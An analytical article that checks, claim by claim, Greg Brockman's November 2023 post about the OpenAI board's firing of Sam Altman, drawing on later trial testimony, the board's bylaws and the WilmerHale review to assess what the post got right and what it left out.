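# Greg Brockman's November 2023 post on the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

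## What the post said and when it appeared

On the evening of Friday 17 November 2023, Greg Brockman published a message of about 200 words on the social network X. He had co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and had been its president until that afternoon. In the message, he described how OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that day and removed Brockman as a director. After nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November and Brockman returned with him, though neither regained his board seat at that point.

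### A board on which four votes were enough

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept overall control, as OpenAI (2023) explained in the blog post announcing Altman's departure. Six people therefore had final authority over a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three of them worked there: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor held equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

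The board had been larger at the start of the year. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced in March that he was stepping down because of investment conflicts, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's Neuralink, left the same month. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in the summer after entering the presidential race. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) gives these dates, but Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* puts Hoffman's exit in January. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it.

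Semafor counted nine directors before these exits and six after. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* puts the board at six by 2022, which is hard to reconcile with three departures in 2023. Nine seems right, based on OpenAI's tax filing for 2021, which Loeber reproduces. It lists ten names, but one is Holden Karnofsky, whose seat Toner appears to have taken that year.

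The difference between nine and six directors mattered because OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of the directors add or remove a member. A majority is five on a board of nine and four on a board of six. Without Altman and Brockman, the board of six had four directors left, so Sutskever and the independent directors could act only if all four agreed. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* makes the same count. Semafor suggested that Hoffman, had he stayed, might have had the stature to stop the move. He might not have needed it, because with all nine directors in place the same four votes would have been one short.

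### The announcement

The board announced that Altman would leave the board and his role as chief executive. It said a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, that the directors gave no examples of this alleged lack of candor and that the company declined to answer questions about it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one.

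The directors mentioned Brockman in one sentence near the end of their announcement. They wrote that he "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and would stay in his role at the company, reporting to the chief executive. "Stepping down" was a euphemism, since he had not chosen to leave the position. The directors also did not state that he was no longer on the board, so readers had to infer it from the preceding paragraph, which listed the four board members without him.

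### Two messages in one evening

Brockman responded with two messages, which later accounts sometimes treat as one. The first was a resignation note to OpenAI's staff, which he also posted on X. He wrote that he was proud of what they had built "since starting in my apartment 8 years ago", then added, "but based on today's news, i quit." (The newsletter AIPressRoom reproduced the note with his original lower case.) He wished his colleagues well and said he still believed in OpenAI's mission of creating safe artificial general intelligence. He did not describe the day's events or criticize the board.

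The post was Brockman's second message, some hours after the first. Fox Business reported that he wrote it "just before midnight Friday night". The report gives no time zone, but the network is based in New York. If the time is Eastern, he wrote the post shortly before nine in the evening in San Francisco, about eight and a half hours after the calls it described, which left time for him and Altman to compare notes.

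Copies of the post embedded on news sites such as NDTV nevertheless carry the date 18 November. The cause seems to be the clock that X uses for embedded posts. If that clock is set to Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of San Francisco in November, anything Brockman posted after 4 p.m. on Friday would carry Saturday's date. The embedded copy of his resignation note is also dated 18 November, but *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023), a Bloomberg report time-stamped 8:22 p.m. Eastern on 17 November, quoted it. It was then still Friday everywhere in the United States, so the embedded date cannot be in US time. By the same reasoning, Brockman posted the note between 4 p.m. and 5:22 p.m. Pacific time, more than three hours before the post.

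### What Brockman claimed, and on whose knowledge

Brockman opened the post by expressing shock and sadness at "what the board did today", then thanked colleagues, customers, investors and everyone who had been in touch. He cautioned that he and Altman were themselves "still trying to figure out exactly what happened", and that what followed was only what they knew. At the end he thanked people again for their support, asked them not to spend time worrying, and promised "greater things coming soon", without saying what these would be or where.

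Between the thanks and the reassurance stand three bullet points, and they hold nearly everything in the post that one can check. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* prints the full text. Split into single statements, the bullet points contain nine claims:

1. On Thursday night, 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman and asked to talk at noon on Friday. Altman knew this first-hand, and the text would have been on his phone. (The four directors signed a document on the removals that same Thursday.)
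2. Altman joined a video call on Google Meet, the noon call, and found every director there except Brockman. Only Altman could know this at first hand; Brockman was the one director missing.
3. On that call Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired and that the news would go out "very soon". This too rests on Altman alone.
4. At 12:19 p.m. on Friday Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call. Brockman knew this first-hand, again with a text behind it.
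5. At 12:23 p.m. Sutskever sent him a Google Meet link. The basis is the same: Brockman, and a message with a time on it.
6. On the Brockman call, which followed, Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat, that he "was vital to the company and would retain his role", and that Altman was out. He heard this himself.
7. OpenAI published the announcement "around the same time". Anyone could see this, though the wording is loose.
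8. The management team found out shortly afterwards. Neither man gave a basis for this, and both would have needed to hear it from others.
9. Murati was the exception, and had known since the night before. This is also second-hand, unless she told one of them herself, which Brockman did not claim.

Some of these claims are more reliable than others. Claims 1, 4 and 5 concern messages that leave a record, and the exact minutes in 4 and 5 look like times Brockman read off a screen. For the noon call, he gave only the scheduled time, not when it began or ended. The account of what people said on the two calls relies on memory, though the calls had taken place less than a day earlier. In claim 6, Brockman wrote that "Greg was told" but did not say who told him or who else was on the line. O'Brien describes it as a call with Sutskever, which is a fair inference from the text message and the link,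 though Brockman did not say so directly.

The last two claims are the weakest. Brockman qualified the sentence about management with "as far as we know", which applies to Murati as much as to her colleagues. Fox Business attributed the statement to Brockman but dropped the qualification. Omitting it makes the post look like stronger evidence of what Murati knew than it is.

Claims 1 to 3 raise a different difficulty, because Brockman had not witnessed the events they describe. The post starts in the first person ("Sam and I"), but the timeline refers to Brockman as "Greg" throughout. DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman quits* remarked on the third person, and TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Ex-CEO and President Say They’re ‘Shocked and Saddened’* treated the post as a joint statement. A text drafted by two people might well read this way, but the style does not prove that they wrote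 it together.

Better evidence of Altman's agreement is that he reposted the message, as Axios reported. He was the only possible source for the noon call outside the four directors, and he shared Brockman's version with his own followers. The repost is still weaker evidence than an account in his own words would have been. In his messages quoted by the press that day, Altman wrote about his feelings and his time at the company (the day had been like "reading your own eulogy while you're still alive") but gave no timeline. The two men also had the same interest in how the day appeared. The repost therefore shows that Altman was content with Brockman's account but does not independently confirm it.

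### Two common mistakes about Brockman

The board removed Brockman as chairman and as a director but intended him to stay on as president, although many retellings say it fired both him and Altman. The announcement and claim 6 of the post agree on this, even though they come from opposite sides of the dispute. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) correctly reported that day that OpenAI had stripped him of the title of chairman but kept him in his operational role, and that he then resigned, "apparently in solidarity with Altman".

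Brockman lost his place on the board, and with it the chair, around midday. He resigned from the company late that afternoon, by his own decision. The other mistake is to say that he gave up the chair in protest. The post does little to prevent either error, because it doesn't mention that he had quit. Someone who hadn't seen the earlier note would read that the board had removed Brockman and fired Altman, and that both would be fine, and could easily conclude that OpenAI had dismissed them together.

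The Decoder's *OpenAI ousts CEO Sam Altman, Greg Brockman quits* (2023) drew another conclusion from the sequence, that OpenAI had "miscommunicated his future role". This seems too strong, because the directors announced what they intended and Brockman's account of the call matches the announcement. But if his times are right, they announced publicly that he was staying at about the same time they told him, and nothing in the post suggests that anyone had asked him first.

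## Checking the timeline claim by claim

Most of the evidence for checking Brockman's timeline comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever testified under oath, and the jury also heard recorded sworn testimony from Toner and Murati.

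Their evidence contradicts none of the nine claims, but it supports some much better than others. Below, a claim is "confirmed" if sworn testimony or a document backs it, "undisputed" if it rests on the post alone but nobody appears to have challenged it, and "incomplete" if it is accurate but omits something that changes its meaning.

### A decision made the day before

The trial's main addition to Brockman's account is a document, which he did not mention and probably did not know about, that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed it on Thursday 16 November. The four directors had therefore already made the decision they delivered on the noon call the next day.

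Field does not say whether the document also removed Brockman from the board. OpenAI's rules made it easier to remove a director than to fire the chief executive, which suggests that the four directors removed him on Thursday too, in the same document or a separate one.

Under OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws, the serving directors are also the corporation's "members", a role roughly like that of shareholders in an ordinary company. The bylaws are attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's registry of charities. Only the members can remove a director, and they need no cause. A majority of them can do so by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Section 228 of the Delaware Code, *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting*, gives members of non-stock corporations the same power unless the certificate of incorporation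 provides otherwise.

Under these rules, the four directors did not need a meeting to remove Brockman, the board's chair, so they could do it without telling him first. Three days after the firing, Fortune (2023) noted that it was unusual for a chair not to know about a meeting to fire the chief executive.

Firing Altman as chief executive required a decision by the board, either at a special meeting or in writing. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director by phone or electronic message. A written decision required every director's consent, a condition that Delaware law also sets, as the legal-services company UpCounsel explains. While Altman and Brockman were still directors, the other four would have had to either warn them of a meeting or get their signatures. Once the four had removed both men, they were the whole board and could dismiss Altman by signing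 unanimously, which is how Field describes the document. If they took this route, they had a procedural reason to remove Brockman, whatever they thought of his conduct.

This reconstruction assumes that the 2016 rules still applied in 2023, but OpenAI had changed or stopped following at least some of them. The bylaws cap the board at seven directors, but nine people sat on it in early 2023. They also make the president the chief executive, but by 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. Majority rule seems to have lasted longer. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, found that a simple majority of the non-profit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). OpenAI then raised the threshold to two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee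 directors.

The bylaws also conflict with OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in December 2015. Under the certificate, which ranks above the bylaws, OpenAI has no members, so nobody could sign a members' consent. Brockman could perhaps have challenged his removal on this ground, but he and Altman were back at the company within five days, which left little reason to go to court.

### The noon call: claims 1 to 3

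Claim 1, that Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask for a talk at noon on Friday, is undisputed. Press reports of Sutskever's testimony do not mention the message. The text looked like a request for a conversation, but on the day he sent it, Sutskever also signed the document dismissing Altman.

Claim 2, that every director except Brockman was on the call, is also undisputed. Brockman may technically have been wrong about who counted as a director. If the four removed both men on Thursday, neither Altman nor Brockman was still on the board at the time of the call, so no director was missing from it. Neither man could have known that.

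Altman gave sworn testimony on 12 May 2026 that bears on claim 3, that Sutskever told him he was being fired and that the news would go out very soon. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) summarised his evidence live. Altman said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not go into why. He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and recalled telling them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." By his account, they replied that it was too late to stop it. Quartz (2026) also reported that the directors gave him little justification beyond a lack of candor, and that he called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

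This confirms the substance of claim 3 but shows that it is incomplete. Brockman did not mention that the directors gave Altman a reason or that Altman objected. The reason was the one in the public announcement, so Altman learned no more about it in private than everyone else did that afternoon.

Altman's testimony is not independent of the post, since he was also Brockman's source for the noon call. He also had an interest in how the jury saw the episode, and Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination accusing him of being a liar. The lack of a rival account from the directors only weakly supports his. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the jury heard Toner's testimony the week before Altman's, and Sutskever's the day before Altman's. Neither was therefore answering his version of the call. The reports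 of Altman's testimony also attribute the words on the call to the board as a whole, so the claim that Sutskever delivered the news still rests on the post.

### Brockman's call: claims 4 to 6

Claims 4 and 5, on when Sutskever sent Brockman the text and the link, are undisputed. Brockman's sworn testimony about the call that followed supports them indirectly.

According to The Verge's *The blip* (2026), Brockman testified that this call lasted eight minutes. He learned during the call that he was off the board and that Altman was out, and nobody gave him a reason for his own removal. The post leaves out both the length of the call and the lack of a reason. The second omission is odd, because mentioning that he got no reason would have helped his case. At the trial he was blunter than in the post, calling the directors' actions "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed". He also said that he quit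 shortly after the call, though his resignation note appeared more than three hours later.

The most contested words in claim 6 are "removed from the board", which do not match the announcement's "stepping down as chairman". Under the 2016 bylaws, a director can resign by giving written notice, or the members can remove him. The announcement left some readers unsure which had happened. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from the same day, quoted the sentence about Brockman and raised the question of whether he was involved in whatever Altman had done or had just disagreed with the other four directors.

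Brockman's wording is the accurate one. He repeated it under oath, and the letter that more than 750 employees signed a few days later also accused the board of having "removed Greg Brockman from the board". Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had cast one of the four votes, signed too, and he confirmed at the trial that he had signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He may not have considered every phrase, but he was in a position to know whether Brockman had resigned.

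The announcement supports the rest of claim 6, except for the words "vital to the company", for which there is only Brockman's account.

### The minutes around the announcement: claim 7

Brockman wrote that OpenAI published its announcement "around the same time" as his call. His testimony allows a closer check. If he joined as soon as the link arrived at 12:23 and stayed for eight minutes, the call ended at about 12:31, or later if he took longer to join.

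The time of the announcement is less certain. Later chronologies put it thirty minutes after the board told the two men, without making clear which call they are counting from. Counting from noon gives about 12:30. Counting from Brockman's call gives a time shortly before one o'clock, which would stretch "around the same time" a good deal. The earlier time fits the post better, and with it the sequence looks like this:

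| Pacific time, 17 November | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Noon call due to start | The post |
| 12:19 | Sutskever texts Brockman | The post |
| 12:23 | Sutskever sends the link | The post |
| About 12:29 | Microsoft hears the news | Unnamed source in Axios; depends on the next row |
| About 12:30 | OpenAI publishes the announcement | Later chronologies, counted from noon |
| About 12:31 | Brockman's call ends | His sworn testimony, added to the time of the link |

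The announcement time and the length of the call are not exact enough to establish whether OpenAI told the public that Brockman was stepping down as chairman while he was still on the call about it. Taken at face value, they put the announcement one minute before the call ended. Either way, he had very little warning, at most seven minutes if the announcement came at 12:30 and roughly half an hour if it came at the later time.

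Some retellings say that Altman had only five to ten minutes' warning. If they mean warning before the announcement, this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the timeline. With an announcement at about 12:30, Altman would have heard the news no earlier than 12:20, after Sutskever had texted Brockman, and the noon call would have had to start about twenty minutes late. If the call began on time, Altman more likely had about half an hour's warning.

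Claim 7 is therefore undisputed, and probably right to within a few minutes.

### Who knew beforehand: claims 8 and 9

Claim 8 is that OpenAI's management team found out shortly after the two calls. This is undisputed, though no sworn evidence bears directly on it, and it needs one correction. Brockman named Murati as the only exception, but Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist as well as a director, had signed the decision on Thursday, so at least two senior people in the company knew in advance.

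The short notice given to Microsoft makes it easier to believe that the directors told few people early. Brockman's post does not mention Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, but a person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft heard about the firing one minute before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had no prior knowledge of it and that a director should have contacted him first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

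These two accounts can both be true. The four directors had signed the decision and told Altman by the minute before the announcement, so a message sent then would have given Microsoft advance notice of the announcement but not of the firing. The message could also have gone to someone other than Nadella. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news summaries, reported his testimony that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him. Either way, Microsoft did not get a proper explanation. Brockman testified that Nadella phoned him to ask whether something terrible had happened, and Nadella said that he could not get clear answers from the directors.

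The trial settled less than might have been expected about claim 9, that Murati had known since the night before. In the parts of her deposition that Field reported, Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman's management but did not say when she learned that the board would fire him. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. That would support the claim if the conversation took place on Thursday, but Field gives no date for it, and it could have taken place the following weekend.

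The four directors named Murati interim chief executive on Thursday, and OpenAI announced her appointment around midday on Friday. They would hardly have published her name without asking her, so she presumably found out on Thursday evening or Friday morning. Brockman's claim that she found out "the night prior" fits this window, and nobody appears to have disputed it.

More importantly, the claim omits that Murati had been one of the directors' sources on Altman well before Thursday. Brockman wrote that she "found out", which suggests she only heard the news earlier than her colleagues. Toner testified that "her conversations with us had been a significant factor in our decision", and complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team so. Brockman may not have known about Murati's role on Friday night, and he qualified the claim with "as far as we know".

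## What the post left out: the reasons for the removals

Brockman explained how the directors told him and Altman about their decision, but not why they had made it. He did not repeat the reason given in the public announcement, that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. He or Altman knew some of the missing background that Friday night, but they almost certainly did not know the rest, because Sutskever and the independent directors had kept it from them. It came out over the next two and a half years, mostly through interviews, investigative reporting and the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*.

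### What the two men could have included

Altman had heard the stated reason on the noon call, and OpenAI had published it by the afternoon, so Brockman chose to leave it out. The omission is understandable in such a short message, and most of his readers had probably seen the announcement. But someone who saw only the post could easily have thought the directors had given no reason.

He also left out earlier disputes over who should sit on the board. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reported that Brockman testified at the trial that he had supported removing Toner, but did not specify a reason. He had also supported removing D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some board business, after Quora launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. WIRED does not date his view of Toner, but he presumably held it while he was still a director. If so, Brockman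 had wanted to remove or restrict two of the three independent directors before they helped to remove him.

Such disputes had happened before. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had considered voting Musk off the board during their negotiations with him over a for-profit company, but Brockman and Sutskever decided this felt "wrong". Several directors later wanted to remove Zilis, who had had twins with Musk. The board voted on it, and Brockman and Sutskever persuaded the others to let her stay.

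Altman knew about the dispute over Toner because he was a party to it. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards and gave a more favorable picture of its rival Anthropic. Toner testified that Altman asked to speak to her and told her he was concerned about the paper, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI (Local News Matters, 2026). She had gone further in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, and that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him (Hetzner, 2024).

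Sutskever testified that he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that at one point he had supported removing her. If he, Altman and Brockman all favored her removal at the same time, they had three of the four votes they needed.

These disputes make the removals look less sudden than they do in the post. They also suggest that the independent directors may have acted partly to protect their own seats. Brockman could have used that point against them, but doing so would have revealed that he had wanted some of them off the board.

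### The Sutskever memos

Brockman wrote that he and Altman were still trying to work out what had happened. This was probably true on the main point, because neither is likely to have known about the two memos Sutskever had sent to the independent directors. Sutskever described the memos under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit.

He said that he had been discussing Altman with the independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page document, which on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He told Musk's lawyer that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

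Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He said he did not show it to Altman because Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also sent the directors a second memo, which criticized Brockman.

Sutskever's doubts were much older than the memos. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 gave him that majority. At the trial he went further, testifying that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This fits the deposition only if he began collecting material long before anyone asked him for screenshots.

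In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The additional pages might be the Brockman memo, but this is a guess. Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman was unfit for a role so consequential for humanity, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

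### How well founded the accusations were

Some of the best evidence against the memo comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which he said that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Field also reported Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision.

Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati told him. For example, he wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this based on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. The memo also included a claim from Murati about how Brockman had left his previous employer, the payments company Stripe. Sutskever did not check it with Brockman.

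He suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether they had and could not recall discussing it with them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to several of the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He told her he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

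Murati's first-hand testimony at the trial partly makes up for this. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She also confirmed that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her concern about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

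Whether the model was reviewed is less clear. Murati said she made sure it went through the review, to be safe. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review, after Altman told the board it did not need one. Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, said he did not know whether it was reviewed. If Murati and Toner were talking about the same model, as seems likely, at least one of them is mistaken. If the model did go through the review, Toner's complaint that it skipped the review is wrong, but that would not affect Murati's accusation that Altman misled her.

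Murati's testimony makes the accusations more credible, but it is not a second source for them, because much of what the directors saw in writing came from her. She also said that Altman had made her job harder.

Sutskever had less reason to exaggerate. He still held shares in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* calls him one of OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders. His criticisms of Altman therefore ran against his financial interest, but his admissions about the memo's weaknesses did not.

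### The directors' case and Altman's answer

Toner and McCauley also relied on their own experience as directors, which did not depend on Murati. In the 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had for years made the board's work difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Her best-known example is that she and her fellow directors learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest.

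Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supports the first example. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She considered Altman a friend, but she was not a neutral witness, because she has four children with Musk and his lawyers represented her at the trial.

At the trial, Toner said no single act had led to the firing. Sutskever had started the process by coming to her with serious concerns, and the directors then acted on a "pattern of behavior". She cited Altman's lack of "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. In the interview, she had said the decision took so long because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and all four directors concluded only after years of this that they could not believe what he told them.

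McCauley gave a similar account. She described "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also spoke of repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior", and said the directors had heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. The phrase "toxic culture of lying" made the headlines (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

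Altman denied under oath that the directors had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." In the testimony the press reported, he mainly disputed claims about his intentions rather than the individual incidents. That is a reasonable answer to the ChatGPT example, in which he is accused of failing to tell the directors something. It is a weaker answer to Murati's account, in which he made a specific, untrue statement about legal advice.

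The new board had already taken Altman's side. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two members of the new board, replied in the same magazine, relying on the WilmerHale review.

### Why the directors removed Brockman

None of this explains why Brockman lost his board seat. The directors gave no reason for this in the announcement or, by his account, on the call. In the reported parts of their testimony, Toner and McCauley cited only Altman's conduct as grounds for the firing.

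The Brockman memo is the most likely place to find a reason. At Sutskever's deposition, his lawyer said that Musk's lawyers had never asked for it. They then tried to obtain it, and in October 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand it over. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly described it as a memo by Brockman. CTech reported that Hixson later declined to start contempt proceedings because his order had set no deadline, and that he gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply unless he obtained a stay.

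On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order. In her ruling, which MLex (2025) quotes, she wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman. Sutskever presumably complied, but there seems to be no public confirmation, and nobody appears to have published the memo's contents.

There are a few hints about what the directors might have held against Brockman. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarizes Keach Hagey's reporting, says Murati told the board that Brockman went around her to deal directly with Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati had to handle complaints about Brockman's leadership style, but it was describing her work in 2024, after the crisis. Sutskever's memo about Altman also included text messages between Altman and Brockman.

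These hints suggest friction with Murati, not dishonesty toward the board. The directors also planned to keep Brockman as president, which would be strange if they had found serious misconduct. They may have wanted him off the board mainly because he was close to Altman and they could not dismiss Altman without warning Brockman while he was a director. Taylor seemed to group Altman and Brockman together when he announced the results of the WilmerHale review. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* quotes him as saying that trust had broken down between the old board "and Sam and Greg". OpenAI's written summary of the review mentions a breakdown of trust only with Altman.

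### Whether the process was fair and whether the decision was justified

Brockman's post describes only how the directors fired Altman, with a call at short notice and an announcement minutes later. Many readers took it as evidence that the directors had been wrong to fire him, but whether a board handled a dismissal fairly is a separate question from whether the decision was right. The WilmerHale review is useful because its findings address both questions.

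A special committee of the new board hired the law firm on 8 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return. In its March 2024 statement, OpenAI said that the firm had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. The firm had examined the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive.

WilmerHale found that the four directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. Sutskever and Murati, who had both helped build the case against Altman, agree with much of this. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

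The directors had some excuse for not warning Altman, since Sutskever feared that Altman would stop them. Interviewing more employees would also have increased the risk of a leak. But Sutskever had been thinking about the removal for a year, and the directors could at least have checked the claim about legal advice with Kwon. Without more checking, they may have based the decision itself on accusations that were wrong.

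WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their announcement "accurately recounted" their decision and the reasons for it. This means that they did fire Altman over a lack of candor, but it does not establish whether they were right about him.

The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct can give a board good grounds to fire someone without obliging it to do so, so this finding does not clear Altman, though people often read it that way. The summary does not include a finding that he had been candid or that the directors were wrong to distrust him.

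WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This appears to conflict with Toner's testimony that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. Both can be true if she meant that the board could not rely on what Altman told it about safety, rather than that a particular product was dangerous.

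The review is hard to weigh because the public has only OpenAI's summary of it. The New Yorker reported that no written report came out, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said people inside the company felt things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented". Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

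Altman had also made his return conditional on the old board leaving and a new one being willing to work with him. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman and Brockman, stayed on the new board. When the review ended, Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI.

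## What the post did in the crisis

Brockman's post strongly shaped press accounts of the firing and helped focus attention on Sutskever. There is much less evidence that it changed the outcome. The staff revolt that brought Altman back reached its full size only after the weekend's talks had failed, and its leaders had better sources of information than the post.

### The only detailed account

On 18 November, Axios noted that OpenAI had been "largely silent" since the announcement, and based its story mostly on the post. The same day, Fortune (2023) used Brockman's sequence of calls. Three days later, Tech Brew (2023) opened its timeline of the crisis with his version of the noon call. All three attributed the account to him, but readers had nothing to compare it with because the directors published no chronology.

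Some coverage went further than Brockman had. In a Saturday roundup, Fortune (2023) ran a headline saying he had accused the board "of going rogue", though in his post he had not accused the directors of breaking any rule.

Brockman wrote that Sutskever had sent both texts and told Altman the news, so readers could easily assume that Sutskever led the removal. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), published shortly after noon Eastern time on Saturday, quoted those lines and placed Sutskever "at the center of the turmoil". By Monday, the WIRED report *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* could mention in passing that people blamed him for coordinating a "boardroom coup".

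The post alone was weak evidence that Sutskever had instigated the removal, since the person who arranges a call and delivers bad news need not be the instigator. The inference turned out to be roughly right, because Sutskever had written the memos and wanted Altman gone, but few people outside the board knew that at the time. Reporters had another reason to look at him. Mollman cited anonymous sources who had told Bloomberg that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how quickly to commercialize AI and how to reduce its potential harm.

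The idea of a coup didn't depend on the post either. Fortune (2023) reported that the angel investor Ron Conway called the firing a "Board coup" on X late on Friday and said it did not do right by "Sam & Greg". He may have written this before Brockman's post appeared, and the passage Fortune quoted does not name Sutskever. The announcement and Brockman's resignation note would have been enough to prompt Conway's comment.

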